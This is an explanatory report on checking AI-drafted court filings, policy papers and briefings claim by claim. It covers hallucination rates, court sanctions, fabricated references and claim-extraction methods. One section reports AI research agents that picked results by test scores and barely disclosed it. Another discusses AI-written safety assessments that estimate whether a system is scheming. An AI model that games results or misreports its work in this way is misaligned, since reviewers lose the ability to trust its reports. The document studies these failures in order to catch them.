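# Claim-level verification and citation requirements for AI-drafted text in high-stakes documents

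## AI-drafted documents and the problem of unsupported statements

Claim-level verification means checking each statement in an AI-written document against identified sources before anyone relies on the document. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported on its own. It is supported if a reader given the identified source would agree that the source states or implies it. Lawyers, clinicians, officials and scientists now use AI systems to draft court filings, hospital briefings, policy papers and journal articles, and some sentences in those drafts, commonly called hallucinations, have no source to support them.

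### Why fluent text can lack a source

A drafting model (the AI system that writes the text) produces a document one word fragment at a time. At each step it computes the probability of each possible next fragment, given patterns in its training text and whatever the user has supplied, and picks one of the more likely ones. Nothing in this procedure links a sentence to a source. References are especially prone to fabrication because they follow a regular format of surname, year, title and journal. A model can fill in that format with plausible parts and so cite a work that does not exist, which is called a fabricated reference.

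Readers are badly placed to notice unsupported statements. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, point out that well-organised prose used to suggest that someone had done the work, whereas models now produce such prose without the work. Both build a checking system at the company Genstrata, so they have an interest in the problem, but the example they give is their own firm's mistake. An AI-drafted message from the firm credited an attorney with an appellate decision that the attorney had written about but never litigated. The attorney and the decision were both real, and the sentence read naturally. Nobody checked it before it went out, and their software flagged it afterwards. This kind of error is called misattribution, in which a real value or statement is attached to the wrong source, experiment or quantity.

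Giving a model the source document and telling it to use only that document does not fully prevent unsupported statements. The document makes words that agree with it more probable but does not rule out others, so the model can still strengthen a verb, swap two numbers, or fill a gap with whatever documents of that kind usually contain.

Since 2023, the company Vectara has measured how often this happens. Its public leaderboard gives each model a set of articles to summarise, and an automatic detector then looks for content in the summaries that the articles do not support. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe the method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and conclude that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text even when they have the relevant material. Hobbs and Hinson report that on the leaderboard of 22 October 2026, the latest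 model from each of Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had a hallucination rate between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Newer models do not always have lower rates. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four of the newest models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a higher rate (12.1 percent) than its older Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0 percent).

Rates from the older version of Vectara's test are not comparable with newer ones, because Vectara made the test harder when it moved from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 (Awadallah and Mendelevitch, *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*). The detector also makes mistakes, which affect the scores. Summarising a supplied article is also easier than writing a legal brief, where the model has to find the authorities as well as describe them. In tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's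 *Handling Hallucinations* cites from a 2025 law journal, commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those tools may have improved since.

### What courts have caught

The best public record of the damage comes from court decisions, because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions about AI-hallucinated content. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* described the database at an early stage, when it held 121 cases. Vaquill, a company that analysed the data, counted 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. By November the total was 2,292, from more than 40 countries.

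That total is a minimum, because Charlotin tracks only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, and says that there are necessarily more fake citations in court filings. The total also can't be converted into a rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI over the same period.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* sorts the errors into three types, and this breakdown is more useful than the total. An authority can be fabricated, meaning that no such case or statute exists. It can be misrepresented, meaning that it exists but does not support the filing's claim. Or the filing can quote words that the authority does not contain. Some filings have only one type of error, and others have all three.

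| Case | Date | Fabricated | Misrepresented | False quotations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (New York, federal) | June 2023 | 10 | 7 | 1 | $5,000 fine; letters to client and judges |
| Coomer v. Lindell (Colorado, federal) | July 2025 | 4 | 5 | 2 | $6,000 in sanctions |
| McNae v. ARAG (Washington, federal) | November 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Filing struck; $100 |
| LaRoche v. LaRoche (Vermont) | November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Counsel must file the order in all their pending Vermont Superior Court cases |
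| Matter of Matos (New York) | November 2025 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Public censure |

Mata v. Avianca became famous for its invented cases, but if the counts do not overlap, 8 of its 18 errors were of other types, as were 7 of the 11 in Coomer v. Lindell. A clerk who checked only whether each cited case existed would have missed those errors.

Fabrication dominates the record as a whole. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton's personal data project on 342 American cases up to October 2025, reports that 91 percent involved hallucinated cases and citations. But this figure probably reflects how errors are detected as much as how filings are drafted. Opposing counsel can expose an invented case in a minute, because a search returns nothing, whereas somebody has to read a misdescribed case to expose it. Misdescribed authorities could therefore make up a good deal more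 of all errors in filings than of the errors that courts have caught. Courts have begun to respond with verification rules, including one that the Tenth Circuit proposed in September 2026.

### Education Scotland's curriculum papers

Outside the courts, there is usually no opponent with a motive to check sources, and errors can remain in a published document for months. Education Scotland, the national agency for school improvement, is preparing a curriculum reform that the Scottish Government's *Next steps in curriculum improvement* describes as the most significant in more than ten years. The agency produced a series of papers setting out the evidence for the changes. Brodie Runciman, a lecturer in teacher education at the University of Edinburgh, found that they contained about 20 references to articles, books and reports that appear not to exist.

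These details are second-hand, from HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error*, an aggregator's summary of a story the Mail helped bring out. One of the suspect references was to *Drama for Change: Empowering Learners Through Performance*, by Francis. Another paper put the number of pupils who had studied Higher PE, a Scottish school qualification in physical education, at more than 200,000, but fewer than 150,000 students sat National 5, Higher and Advanced Higher qualifications in all subjects combined that summer.

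The references and the pupil count are different kinds of error, and the same check would not catch both. Anyone can search a library catalogue and find that *Drama for Change* is missing. But the pupil count might have come with a real citation to official statistics, and a search for the cited work would then have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, a reader must either check the number against the statistics or know enough about Scottish schools to see that one subject at one level cannot have more pupils than every subject at three levels. The number may be invented, or it may be a real count of something else that was misattributed.

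Runciman told officials about the errors in April 2026. Education Scotland corrected the papers and added a note that it had used AI to edit the text. Runciman suspects that AI generated the content, because the false references were central to the evidence. The agency denies this and maintains that the tool did not cause the inaccuracies, which also included garbled French and Spanish and a paper that placed the Last Supper on a Friday, according to HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Errors Spark Curriculum Reform Crisis*. The story became public in November. On 27 November, the executive council of the teaching union NASUWT called for an investigation and a change to the reform timetable, according to HeadTopics' *NASUWT Demands Halt to SNP Curriculum Reform Following AI Errors*.

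*Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports at least 15 fabricated sources in the ten-year education plan that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released in August 2025. The plan was 418 pages long and took 18 months to write. According to DigiconAsia, some of the fabricated references came from style guides, where they were labelled as fictitious examples. Educators suspected AI use. Fake references have also appeared in academic publishing, and *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes the retraction of an editorial that a journal's own editors wrote.

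The check would have caught the false reference whether a machine or a tired official wrote it. Who wrote it matters for deciding who is to blame.

### A hypothetical hospital briefing

A hypothetical case illustrates the checks. A hospital is deciding whether to adopt drug X, which might prevent readmissions. A manager gives a drafting model a study and the national guideline and asks for a short briefing. The draft has five sentences.

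| Sentence in the draft | What the sources contain |
|---|---|
| 1. A study of 412 patients found that drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent. | The study was observational. The readmission rate was 18 percent among treated patients and 24 percent among untreated patients. |
| 2. Drug X prevents readmissions. | The same observational study. |
| 3. The national guideline says that drug X "should be offered" to over-65s. | The guideline's wording is "may be considered". |
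| 4. No serious side effects occurred. | No mention of side effects. |
| 5. The hospital should adopt drug X. | Nothing further. |

The briefing reads well, and both of its sources exist. A search for fabricated references would pass it without comment.

Sentence 1 misattributes a figure from the study by presenting 18 percent, the readmission rate among treated patients, as the size of the reduction. The actual difference between treated and untreated patients is 6 percentage points, or a quarter of the untreated rate. Sentence 2 treats that difference as an effect of the drug, but the study was observational. The researchers did not decide who got the drug, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. The guideline sentence contains a false quotation of the sort that Vermont's court dealt with. It replaces "may be considered", which leaves the decision to doctors, with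 "should be offered", which directs them to act. Sentence 4 treats the lack of any mention of side effects in the sources as good news, when there may have been none or nobody may have looked. The final recommendation is based on all of these faulty claims.

### The steps of verification, and two ways to get it wrong

Full verification has five steps. An organisation restricts what the drafting model may write, requires a source for each claim, checks that the source supports the claim, removes or corrects whatever fails, and measures how much the process missed. The order matters because nobody can compare a claim with its source until the draft identifies one. For the guideline sentence, the hospital might require the model to copy guideline wording exactly and cite the paragraph it came from. A check against that paragraph would show that "should be offered" does not appear there, and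 the phrase would be corrected to "may be considered". The hospital would then have people examine a sample of finished briefings for similar errors.

In this report, a reviewer is a person who judges whether a claim is supported, and a checker is an automated system that does the same. Both judge support, which is different from truth. Drug X may prevent readmissions, and a randomised trial might show this next year, but sentence 2 would still be unsupported by the sources the manager supplied. Similarly, if the study's researchers had miscounted, a sentence giving the readmission rate among treated patients as 18 percent would be supported but false.

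A check's false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of supported claims it flags. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models as checkers on a large public benchmark. Each had a false acceptance rate of about 33 percent and a false rejection rate of about 11 percent.

The effect of those rates on a real document depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported before any check. If a document has 1,000 claims and a base rate of 10 percent, such a checker catches 67 of the 100 unsupported claims and misses 33. It also flags 99 of the 900 supported claims, so about 60 percent of its flags are false alarms. If the hospital deletes everything flagged, about 4 percent of the remaining claims are unsupported.

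If a better drafting model lowers the base rate of unsupported claims to 2 percent, the same checker misses only about 7 of them. But it raises about 108 false alarms while catching 13 real errors, so nearly nine in ten flags are wrong. An expert must spend time on each false alarm, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms lead people to ignore the checker.

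## What counts as a claim, and what a list of claims leaves out

Before anyone can check a draft claim by claim, somebody has to decide what the claims are and list them. Mistakes in the list are hard to notice later because the checker sees only the list. Nobody checks a statement that was left out, and if a statement is listed in a weaker form, the checker judges the weaker form.

### Claims and other kinds of sentence

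A claim must be a statement that evidence could support or contradict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) limits the term to statements that a person could objectively verify as true or false from empirical evidence. When the task is to check a draft against its sources, the evidence is whatever those sources contain.

Opinions, recommendations, forecasts and definitions all fail this test as written. "Drug X is a promising option" expresses a valuation, and "the hospital should adopt drug X" proposes an action. "Drug X will save money next year" cannot be checked until next year, and "a readmission is any return within 30 days" states how the author will use a word. But most such sentences can be reworded as a related claim that can be checked. For example, a reader can look up whether "the finance department forecasts a saving"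 is true. An organisation can therefore make much of this text checkable by requiring the draft to attribute it, although the check then shows only that somebody made the forecast, which may still be a bad one.

Many sentences mix claims with wording that is not a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence stating that the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, where the two counts are claims but "iconic" is not.

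### From FActScore to Claimify

Splitting text into small claims became standard practice with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They found that a sentence from the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces, so one verdict per sentence was too coarse. They had models write short biographies, broke these into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and paid people to check every fact against Wikipedia. A text's score is a simple proportion:

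score = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5 percent. Both systems are long out of date, but the method is still used, with the same assumptions. Min and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute whether a fact is supported, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies roughly fit these assumptions, but a hospital briefing does not, since an error about side effects could do far more harm than an error about the number of patients. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

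Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, adds steps before splitting text into claims. It takes the text one sentence at a time and gives a language model some of the neighbouring sentences as context.

1. **Select.** The model discards the sentence if nothing in it is checkable, keeps it whole if everything is, and otherwise rewrites it to keep only the checkable part.
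2. **Resolve ambiguity.** In "They will update the policy next year", the context has to settle who "they" are, which policy and which year. Grammar can be ambiguous too. If AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", perhaps each company did both, or perhaps each did one. The model picks a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it, and otherwise sets the whole sentence aside.
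3. **Split.** The model breaks what remains into separate claims.
4. **Restore context.** Each claim gets the words it needs to stand alone, in square brackets if they were only implied, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Claimify set aside up to 5.4 percent of sentences as ambiguous, depending on the model. In a court filing or a hospital briefing, someone should send such sentences back to the author. If careful readers can't agree on what a sentence claims, it needs rewriting whether or not a source supports it.

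An extractor can also hide an error by correcting it. Suppose the briefing's third sentence misquotes the national guideline as "should be offered", and the extractor changes this to the correct "may be considered". The checker then passes the claim, and the false quotation stays in the briefing. To prevent this, the extraction instructions in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tell the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong or contradictory. Strict copying conflicts with restoring context. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise because they show reviewers which words the extractor added.

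### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier extraction methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They measured whether each claim followed from its source sentence, and whether the claims captured the checkable information and left out the rest.

They also tested claims for missing context. In one of their examples, a sentence describes John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find Smith opposing regulation of health care and reject the claim, although the original sentence was right. So for each claim they wrote a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both, and counted the claim as adequate if the added context made no harmful difference to the verdict.

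| Method | Claims that follow from the source sentence | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information kept out | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify has the best balance, but it still missed about one in eight checkable pieces of information, which later checks can't recover. For 11.5 percent of its claims, context missing from the claim changed the verdict. The selection step contributed the most to the combined coverage score, which fell from 83.7 to 54.4 percent without that step but only to 75.9 percent without the ambiguity step.

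The developers ran these tests themselves on a single dataset, and a language model did most of the scoring, though they checked samples by hand. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. Eleven had faulty extractions, mostly slight shifts in meaning or incomplete splits, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

Missing dates are harder to deal with. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" has no ambiguous phrase for Claimify to flag, but nobody can check it without knowing what period it covers. Excluding every undated sentence would leave little to check in many documents.

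### How finely to split

Splitting claims into smaller ones has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but that further splitting eventually produces "California exists". They left how finely claims are split out of their evaluation for this reason, and because earlier studies had found no consistent benefit from finer splitting.

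Splitting a sentence into claims that are too small loses context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. One extraction method produces only the claim that France has 64.5 million people, which a source that includes the overseas departments would contradict. Another keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even if the population is right. TriQua's own method stores a core statement with its conditions attached and marks which part is wrong.

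Researchers still disagree about whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain, at two to four times the cost. *CREDENCE* (2026) found gains on all five of its test sets, from 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. But Liu and colleagues found that a large model given short claims and the relevant evidence did best without splitting. On one set of scientific claims, it scored 89.0 without splitting and 87.2 with TriQua, although the set had only 89 claims.

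The strength of the checker may explain much of the conflict. CREDENCE used a model with 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used one with 397 billion, which may be able to keep track of a complex claim without splitting it. Evidence also matters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each piece has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the pieces are reliable, but can otherwise have no effect or do harm.

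Splitting a sentence into claims shows a reviewer which part failed, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A sensible rule is to split wherever one part could be right and another wrong, keep every condition that affects the verdict, and then recheck the original sentence as a whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a recheck of this kind, testing whether the reasons for a verdict still hold once the pieces are recombined.

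The first sentence of the hospital briefing shows how much depends on the split. The table assumes that the study did have 412 patients.

| What the checker receives | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A study of 412 patients found that drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent. | Unsupported |
| There was a study of drug X. It had 412 patients. It measured readmissions. It reported a figure of 18 percent. | All four supported |
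| Drug X cuts readmissions by 18 percent. | Depends on which studies the checker finds |
| The study had 412 patients. The study found that drug X cut readmissions by 18 percent [compared with untreated patients]. | First supported, second unsupported |

The over-fine version gets a perfect score because it separates the 18 percent from what it measures, and the error was in linking the two. The version without "a study found" can fail if the checker searches beyond the hospital's two sources. The checker may then find an unrelated trial with an 18 percent reduction and mark the claim as supported, although the study in the briefing did not find what the claim says.

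Sentence 5, "The hospital should adopt drug X", is a recommendation, so a selection step would discard it. Excessive splitting might instead extract "drug X is available to hospitals", which is probably true but irrelevant. Restoring the context gives "[The study and the guideline show that] the hospital should adopt drug X", which can be judged and is unsupported. The managers will act on this sentence, but whether it gets a favourable verdict, an unfavourable one or none depends on how it is extracted.

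### Supported claims in a misleading document

A document can mislead even when each of its claims is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. They broke each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had a model retell them as though they had happened in the new order. In one true story, Mike was violent, Amy left him, and she later went out with John. In the shuffled version, Amy goes out with John first, which seems to provoke Mike's violence.

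They then measured how well checkers could tell the true summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore scored 50.5. The best checker, GPT-4o mini given the whole text at once, scored 64.2. Newer models would probably do better, but a stronger model would not fix a method that discards the order of events before checking.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models combine facts about different people with the same name into one biography. Each fact can be verified, but the biography describes a person who does not exist.

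Better extraction can fix both problems. "The violence came after the outing" is a false claim that a careful extractor would list. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that tests the order of events, and it beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points. Omission, selective reporting and unstated conclusions are harder to catch, because the text may contain no false statement to extract.

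#### Omission of a material fact

Suppose the hospital corrects its briefing to read, "In a study of 412 patients, 18 percent of those who took drug X were readmitted, compared with 24 percent of those who did not. The guideline states that the drug 'may be considered' for over-65s." The sources support both sentences, but most readers will still conclude that drug X prevents readmissions, because the briefing no longer mentions that the study was observational.

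Research on omissions has mostly dealt with news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that missing background was the main reason headlines misled, and that adding the missing background or condition was often enough to correct them. The briefing can be corrected the same way, by adding only the word "observational" and a clause explaining what it means. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions into eight types, including missing comparisons, missing consequences and understated severity. The categories come from news stories, but those three would make a decent checklist for a medical or policy document.

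#### Selective reporting of true results

When a draft omits a fact, that fact is usually somewhere in the source, but selective reporting can happen before the source is written. If a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A paper that reports only the false positive accurately describes a real analysis, so a briefing that cites the paper for that result is supported by its source.

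*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that run experiments and write up the results. In machine learning, researchers should choose a method by its performance on training and validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. The experimenters gave each system five candidate results to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate on training and validation had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept its choice. Agent Laboratory chose the best candidate in 78.5 percent of trials before the swap and 43.5 percent after it. The AI Scientist v2 fell from 82 to 31.5 percent, and after the swap it chose the worst candidate 49 percent of the time, which it had never done before.

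The finished paper shows little evidence of this kind of selection. A language model looking for it with only the paper caught 32 percent of the cases and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the clean papers. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent.

These systems are more than a year old, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which AI agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once this out-of-scope selection was removed. The researchers also built software that traces reported numbers to experiment files, but they caution that an experiment can be unsound even if its numbers are traceable. By contrast, *Can AI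 agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented results, though it covered only two projects, which is too few to settle the matter. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people had expected cherry-picking.

One defence is to make the selection itself a claim. If a draft has to state how many analyses its authors ran and which they had planned in advance, a reviewer with the logs can check the statement. Preregistration does this for human studies by having researchers publish their plan before seeing any results. It works less well for research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, because a researcher can quietly run the analysis before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes registering the analysis for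 a model that has not been released yet.

#### A conclusion that no single source states

Policy papers and briefings are written to draw conclusions from several sources, and often none of the sources states the conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) measured how well AI agents do this on SciConBench, a benchmark of about 9,100 health questions with conclusions written by experts. The study broke the agents' conclusions into atomic facts and scored them on precision (how much of what the agent wrote was right) and recall (how much of the experts' conclusion it included). The best agent in the original study had a combined score of 0.337 out of 1, though later models may well have improved on this. This scoring requires an expert's answer, which a hospital that needs a briefing does not yet have.

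### AI-written safety assessments

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute apply the problem to a document with very high stakes, the overall safety assessment of a new AI system. The assessment is the final product of a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. It estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The researchers argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents writing it are not trying to deceive anyone.

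Part of the argument concerns errors within single pieces of research. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much the results show about that risk. People often misjudge this and cannot easily tell when they have. Training an agent on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested.

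The rest concerns combining results, which can go wrong even when every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are very reassuring. But they may all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

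Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose scheming starts at even odds and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lowering the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose a reader who has seen all ten papers still gives a 10 percent chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are not evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5 percent, roughly 50 times higher. In both cases, a claim-level check would find ten supported descriptions of ten papers.

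Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a large judgement into smaller ones helps if the smaller ones are easier to get right. They doubt that this is enough, because some of the pieces, such as how relevant an experiment is, still require judgement, and because existing methods for recombining them do not deal with correlated uncertainty.

Their paper makes an argument and does not measure how often such failures happen. They acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses. Their case that AI research will be worse is plausible but mostly untested, and it is strongest where mistakes cannot be corrected. A hospital that adopts drug X can watch its readmission rate and stop using the drug, whereas the developers of a dangerous AI system might not get a second attempt. I think the conclusion applies less strongly to ordinary briefings, but the point about shared assumptions applies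 to any document that relies on the number of its sources.

### Checking from the source to the draft

Claim-level checks normally compare each claim in the draft with the source. Finding omissions requires the reverse, checking whether the important content of the source appears in the draft. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this with a statistical guarantee. The method produces a summary by deleting sentences from the source, and it limits how often too many important ones are left out.

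The user collects documents in which the important sentences are already marked, and sets two targets, for example that at least 80 percent of summaries should keep at least 80 percent of the important sentences. A model then gives every sentence an importance score. For each marked document, the user finds the highest cut-off score that still keeps at least 80 percent of the important sentences. With 100 marked documents, the method adopts the 20th lowest of the 100 cut-offs.

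The guarantee follows from counting. If a new document is of the same kind as the 100 marked ones, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among theirs. In 81 of those positions, it is above the adopted cut-off, so the summary has an 80.2 percent probability of meeting the target. For *n* marked documents and a permitted failure rate α, the probability of success is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). The guarantee holds even if the importance scores are poor, though poor scores make the summaries longer.

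The summaries are also long. In transcripts of company earnings calls, only 10 percent of sentences were important, but at the 80 percent targets the best scoring model could remove just 37 percent of the text. Asking GPT-4o mini to write a summary that keeps a given share of the important content produced much shorter summaries, but only 55 to 70 percent of them met the target. Using the method to select sentences and a model to rewrite them did much better than asking alone and was equally concise, but the guarantee no longer holds after rewriting.

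The guarantee is an average over documents, so it says nothing definite about any one of them. It also depends on who did the marking. An administrator might not mark the sentence about study design that a doctor would insist on. And it covers only what the source contains, so it cannot reveal analyses that the researchers never reported. (A related method filters unsupported claims out of a draft, and belongs with the other ways of removing them.)

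The reverse check, which Kuwahara and colleagues used to score rewritten summaries, may be the most useful part for the hospital. A model judges whether the summary still conveys each important source sentence. If a doctor had marked "this was an observational study" as important, the two-sentence briefing would fail.

### Writing out the premises

If no source states a conclusion, its premises can still go on the list of claims. For sentence 5, the premises might be the following.

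| Premise of "The hospital should adopt drug X" | Verdict | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X reduces readmissions. | Unsupported | The observational study |
| The reduction would also occur among this hospital's patients. | Unsupported | The observational study |
| The side effects are acceptable. | Unsupported | Nothing |
| The guideline permits the drug for these patients. | Supported for over-65s | The guideline |
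| The benefit is worth the cost. | Unsupported | Nothing |

Software can do some of this work. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts the premises behind the verdicts in published fact-checks and rewrites each as a sentence that stands alone. This is possible because fact-checkers write down their reasons. The briefing never mentions cost, so someone who knows how hospitals choose drugs has to add that row.

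The last column guards only roughly against the problem of the ten papers. The first two premises rest on the same study, so if that study is misleading, both fail, and a reader should not count them as separate reasons. The column will not reveal an assumption nobody has noticed. Even with five supported premises, the managers would still have to decide whether they add up to a reason to adopt the drug.

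## Which kinds of claim matter most

A long policy paper can have hundreds of claims, and reviewers rarely have time to check them all with equal care. Which claims to check first depends on how often claims of that type are wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how likely a reader is to notice it. Multiplying the three gives a rough priority:

priority = chance that the claim is unsupported × harm if it is wrong × chance that no reader notices

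Suppose a drafting model gets 1 drug dose in 100 wrong and 10 patient counts in 100, and a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as a wrong count. If readers miss both errors equally often, both deserve equal attention. But if readers miss half of the wrong doses and only a tenth of the wrong counts, doses deserve five times as much attention. Most studies measure only one of error frequency, how often readers miss errors, and harm, so any ranking has to combine evidence from different documents and models.

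### Eight types of claim

| Type | Example | What makes it hard to support |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "The readmission rate was 18 percent." | The digits can match the source while the unit, the group or the comparison does not. |
| Dates and durations | "The contract ends in March." | A source may give several dates, such as when the parties signed and when the terms took effect. |
| Quotations | "The guideline says 'may be considered'." | Every word must match, and the surrounding text can change the meaning. |
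| Obligations and permissions | "The supplier must insure the goods." | The verb, the conditions and the exceptions all have to survive. |
| Causal claims | "Drug X prevents readmissions." | The source must have ruled out other explanations. |
| Generalisations | "Drug X works in older people." | The source studied particular people, at particular doses, for a limited time. |
| Claims of absence | "No serious side effects occurred." | The source must show that somebody looked. |
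| Statements about named people | "Dr Shah approved the protocol." | The person and the event can both be real and have nothing to do with each other. |

A sentence can make several types of claim at once. In the hospital briefing, "Drug X prevents readmissions" is both a causal claim and a generalisation, and the altered guideline wording is both a quotation and an obligation.

Claims of absence are hard to check because a source may neither support nor contradict them. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, give the example of an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note) that records "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain. *CuraView* (2026), which classifies errors in clinical documents, describes a similar problem with invented events, such as an operation the patient never had. Nothing in the record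 contradicts the operation, so a checker can only flag it as unsupported. For sentence 4 of the briefing, a reviewer should look for a statement that the researchers monitored side effects and found no serious ones.

Errors about named people can also harm them. A doctor wrongly said to have approved a protocol may have to answer for its results.

### How often each type is wrong

The best evidence that error rates differ by type of claim comes from contracts. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) used 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause. They gave four models the full text of each contract and asked them to extract every clause of each type, or to answer that the contract had none. Three runs of each model produced 249,252 answers in total. Another model compared the extracted clauses with the experts' versions.

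Their main error rate covers only clauses that a model correctly reported as present:

error rate = clauses found but with wrong content ÷ all clauses correctly found

It therefore leaves out clauses the model missed or invented. The numeric group includes liability caps and minimum orders, and the obligation group includes non-compete and insurance terms. The factual group consists of the document's name, its parties and the governing law.

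| Model | All types | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |

All four models were wrong about twice as often on numeric and obligation clauses as on dates and durations. This difference is not visible in the first column, where the models look about equally unreliable.

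The ranking of clause types is more trustworthy than the error rates themselves. The judging model failed an answer if it lacked any exception or condition in the experts' version, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. Between 62 and 71 percent of the errors concerned the scope of a clause, so a 70 percent error rate on numeric clauses does not mean that 70 percent of the figures were wrong. A liability cap, for example, has conditions and exceptions as well as an amount, and in that respect it is more like an obligation than a date. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the contracts are all American commercial ones.

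Yadav and Gurugubelli offer two explanations for the gap. The first, that obligations have more parts that can go wrong, is surely true. They also suggest that models replace the contract's figures with typical ones, such as a $5 million cap. Their evidence is that numeric clauses failed often even though the instructions defined them carefully. This evidence is weaker, since careful definitions could fail to help for many other reasons.

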